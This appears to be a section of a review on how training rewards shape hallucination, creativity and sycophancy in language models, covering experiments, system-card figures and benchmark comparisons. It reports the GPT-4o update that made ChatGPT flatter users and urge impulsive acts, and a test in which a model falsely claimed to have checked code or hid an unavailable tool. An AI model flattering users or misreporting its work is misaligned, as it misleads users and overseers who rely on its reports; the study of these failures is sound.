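*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the word game Codenames, which avoids the need to judge creativity. One player gives a one-word clue that should link several target words, and another player guesses which words it refers to. For example, "platform" could link chair, altar and stage. The reward is the share of target words guessed, minus the share of non-target words guessed and the share of guesses that aren't on the board. With four target words and four non-target words, guessing three targets and one non-target gives a reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

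They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3,680 such tasks. The table shows the results on one measure of diversity and two reasoning tests. The diversity measure is the share of different words in 100 lists of ten unrelated words. The reasoning tests are AIME 2024, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, which has multiple-choice science questions.

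| Model | Different words | AIME 2024, problems solved | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 20% → 10% | 13 → 17 | 41% → 47% |
| 4B | 16% → 11% | 20 → 21 | 53% → 55% |
| 8B | 26% → 28% | 24 → 20 | 61% → 59% |

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that the smaller models gained precision but lost creativity, while the largest gained creativity and lost a little precision. The smaller models clearly lost variety, but one still improved on 14 of the 23 creativity measures and the other on 12. The 8B model improved on 20, mostly by small amounts. Its loss of precision comes largely from four AIME problems, and Deshpande and colleagues warn that a few items can change that score substantially. They also didn't train a control model by reinforcement learning on a task without word association, so the game may not have caused these changes.

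None of the reasoning tests measures unsupported claims. They grade only a final number or a chosen option, so a model can write several false sentences and still get full marks, as Atmakuru and Goyal's models often did. A wrong answer may come from an algebra mistake. GPQA-Diamond depends on scientific knowledge, but choosing the wrong option doesn't necessarily involve fabrication, and an answer of "I don't know" earns no credit.

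The training made responses to the creativity tests 1.4 times as long for the 8B model and nearly 2.5 times as long for the 1.7B model. This leaves more room for unsupported claims, but nobody counted them. Deshpande and colleagues advise, as a sensible precaution rather than a finding, against using their models where factual accuracy is critical.

### Does reducing hallucination reduce creativity?

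If invention and creativity depended on the same ability, suppressing hallucination should also make models less creative. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected this in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* and tested three methods of suppressing hallucination on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All three work while the model answers and require no training.

*Chain of Verification* has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and revise. *DoLa* compares the predictions of the network's early and late layers and favours words whose probability rises from the early layers to the late ones. The third method, retrieval, adds relevant documents to the prompt.

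The researchers measured *divergent thinking*, the production of varied and unusual ideas, in two ways. For programming problems, they used the share of techniques in the model's solution that didn't appear in a set of human solutions. For stories, they measured how rarely the model repeated sequences of words.

| Method | Change on programming problems | Change on stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for the smallest model, +2% to +4% for two others, mixed for Mistral 7B | +2% to +8% |
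| DoLa | Mostly −0.5% to −2.5% | −2% to −8% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, with no clear direction | Not tested |

*Convergent thinking*, which here meant writing correct programs and coherent stories that respected the given constraints, barely changed with any method. Chain of Verification and DoLa had opposite effects, which is evidence against a simple rule that less hallucination means less creativity. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Chain of Verification's checking questions prompt a model to consider alternatives, while DoLa may suppress early layers that contribute to variety. They suspect retrieval had little effect because the retrieved documents weren't very relevant.

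However, the experiments didn't measure hallucination in these tasks, so the methods may not have reduced it there. The measures of divergence are also crude. A program that fails its tests can score well for unusual techniques, and longer stories tend to repeat more word sequences, so a method that shortens stories could appear to make them more varied.

Training a model to avoid unsupported claims can have a larger effect. In the HARPO experiments, training with the faithfulness reward alone cut the creative-writing score by 43% and the score on general requests by 53%. The model's summaries also became shorter. The model seems to have become terse and cautious on everything, so the result is weak evidence of a specific conflict between creativity and faithfulness.

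## Reports on deployed systems

The controlled experiments mostly used small open models, each trained with one or two rewards. Developers of commercial assistants combine many rewards and change the mix between releases. They publish little about this, but OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of one change that went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days after the rollout began, the company changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and then restored the previous version.

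The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Adding a new reward can train a model to agree with users rather than correct them, even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward gives 1.0 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.4 to one that agrees, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 1.0. If the two rewards count equally, the correction scores 0.6 and the agreeable answer 0.7. The agreeable answer scores higher whenever the ratings carry more than about 43% of the weight.

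OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI gives no results for a version without the ratings.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward and was unlikely to expose the reward's faults. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. It tested for hallucinations but used the results more to track progress than to block a release. It has since promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch.

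The episode mostly concerned flattery and emotional validation. A model can tell users that their anger is justified without making a false claim about the world, and OpenAI published no count of false statements before and after the update. The episode is therefore decent evidence that user ratings can make a deployed model more agreeable, as the research on sycophancy predicts, but weak evidence about invented facts.

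### Developers' own tests

In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model), OpenAI compared the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an October version revised for sensitive conversations. Accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. If both figures are shares of all questions, the model attempted about 95% of them before the update and 96% after, so extra guessing explains little of the change. The warmth experiments found changes in the same direction, but these differences are small and the update may have changed more than tone.

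Newer releases don't always make fewer errors either. The table shows results from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as Aigazine summarised them. A language model with web access checked answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
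| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine describes a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30% to 40%. The share of answers with a major error fell by 34% compared with GPT-5.1, but by only 21% compared with GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 had a higher share than GPT-5.

OpenAI tested its 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on these conversations and was less likely to repeat the flagged error, especially with little time to reason. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set are much higher than in ordinary use.

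Choosing the conversations this way could also favour the newer model. Suppose two models each make errors on 10% of prompts, but the second fails on only half of the prompts where the first failed. If many of the flagged errors came from Sol, Astra would look better on those prompts even without any overall improvement. A random sample of conversations would avoid this problem.

The same system card reports tests of the claims models make about their own work. In one test, OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as saying they had checked a program when they hadn't. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another, the task required a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. This second test resembles the request in InstructGPT's training data to look something up on Google.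 Astra's lower rates suggest that a more capable assistant doesn't necessarily make up results more often. However, OpenAI ran the tests without the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour in its products.

OpenAI also reports health scores adjusted for length. On HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. Sol's adjusted score was 60.5, and its answers were slightly longer, so Astra didn't gain its advantage by writing more. The score measures the general quality of an answer and doesn't count unsupported claims.

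Anthropic reports admissions of uncertainty separately from wrong answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model was wrong on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2% in a multilingual test based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. It was therefore right on about 33% of all the questions, and on roughly 73% of those it answered. When a question rested on a false premise, Mythos Preview handled it honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

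Expert work can involve unsupported claims that are harder to score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's system card on an exercise in which teams of specialists used Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026. The model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and cited literature that was only superficially relevant, and a test made up of short-answer questions would not detect either fault.

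### Accuracy and abstention in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' current version of the test that Jackson and colleagues built, provides an outside check. Its net score, formerly called the Omniscience Index, is right answers minus wrong ones. Its hallucination rate again covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score at 54. Fable's net score of 46 implies 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, so its right answers A and wrong answers W must satisfy

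A − W = 54 and W = 0.11 × (100 − A),

which gives an A of about 59 and a W of about 5.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Abstained or partly right | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Right, out of right and wrong answers | 76% | 93% |

Fable was more accurate than Carbon, but when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one far more often. It gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

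Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, at 4%. (The headline of Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, credits Carbon with this instead.) But Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. These three models suggest a trade-off between accuracy and caution, but picking the leader of each ranking tends to produce that pattern, so they don't show how accuracy and hallucination rates are related across all models.

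The best scores on both measures have improved. The first row below comes from the test's launch, and the second comes from a table Artificial Analysis published in April 2026.

| Date | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39% (Grok 4) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| April 2026 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| November 2026 | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

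The last row comes from a harder version of the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' net scores, so the table probably understates the gain in accuracy. Developers don't seem to have achieved these scores by training on the published questions, because net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

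The developers' relative strengths have also changed. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. A year later, an Anthropic model had the highest accuracy and a hallucination rate of 69%.

Developers now have some incentive to improve both measures. According to Raschka, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of a model's score in the latest version of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, and avoiding hallucinations counts for 5%. If the ranking simply adds the two, they contribute about 10.3 points to Carbon's total and 8.4 to Fable's, although Fable is more accurate. Rewarding models for avoiding hallucinations partly addresses the complaint by Kalai and colleagues that benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know".

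However, the hallucination rate would be a poor target by itself. If Fable replaced one abstention per 100 questions with a right answer, its rate would rise from 69% to 71%, because its 22 wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

### What developers disclose about training

OpenAI's descriptions of its training are too general to show what reduced the errors. The OpenAI system card for GPT-5 claims significant advances in reducing hallucinations and sycophancy. For Astra, OpenAI mentions changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to how answers are graded during reinforcement learning. It also says that it taught the model to apply the company's written rules for behaviour by working through many examples, and that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* credits Astra with state-of-the-art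 factuality and says that the smaller models in the same family had similar training.

None of these descriptions gives an error rate for the same model before and after training against unsupported claims. The comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol involves two finished products, which could differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training.

According to Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that its Astra for Law made 95% fewer material hallucinations per assignment than Claude Opus 5.5 on a legal benchmark of 120 assignments. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit on the benchmark. The difference may be real and useful to lawyers, but it is weak evidence about how either company tuned its model, because Astra for Law combines a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a legal search index and special instructions.

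Outside tests don't solve this problem, because even independent testers such as Artificial Analysis can test only the models that developers make available, and these rarely include the base models. The products also change quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies in that month, including a successor to Fable 5.1.

### How the trend compares with the controlled experiments

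The scores are consistent with the experiments that rewarded models for admitting ignorance. Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it is wrong more often. The two models must differ in when they abstain. A difference in rewards could easily account for Fable's 17 extra wrong answers, since changing the reward for abstention had a larger effect in the TruthRL experiments. But the scores don't show whether Google and Anthropic used different rewards.

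A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience may also partly reflect how well a model follows instructions, if the prompt in the current version still includes an instruction to answer only when confident. The model might guess more often in an ordinary conversation without that instruction.

Since 2025, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly done better on their developers' factual tests, and the leading models in outside tests have answered more questions correctly or abstained more appropriately than their predecessors. This is evidence against the idea that making assistants more helpful must make them less truthful. Training for helpfulness may still have added errors, though. If a new model makes 13 errors where the old one made 20, better knowledge may have removed 10 errors while tuning added 3.
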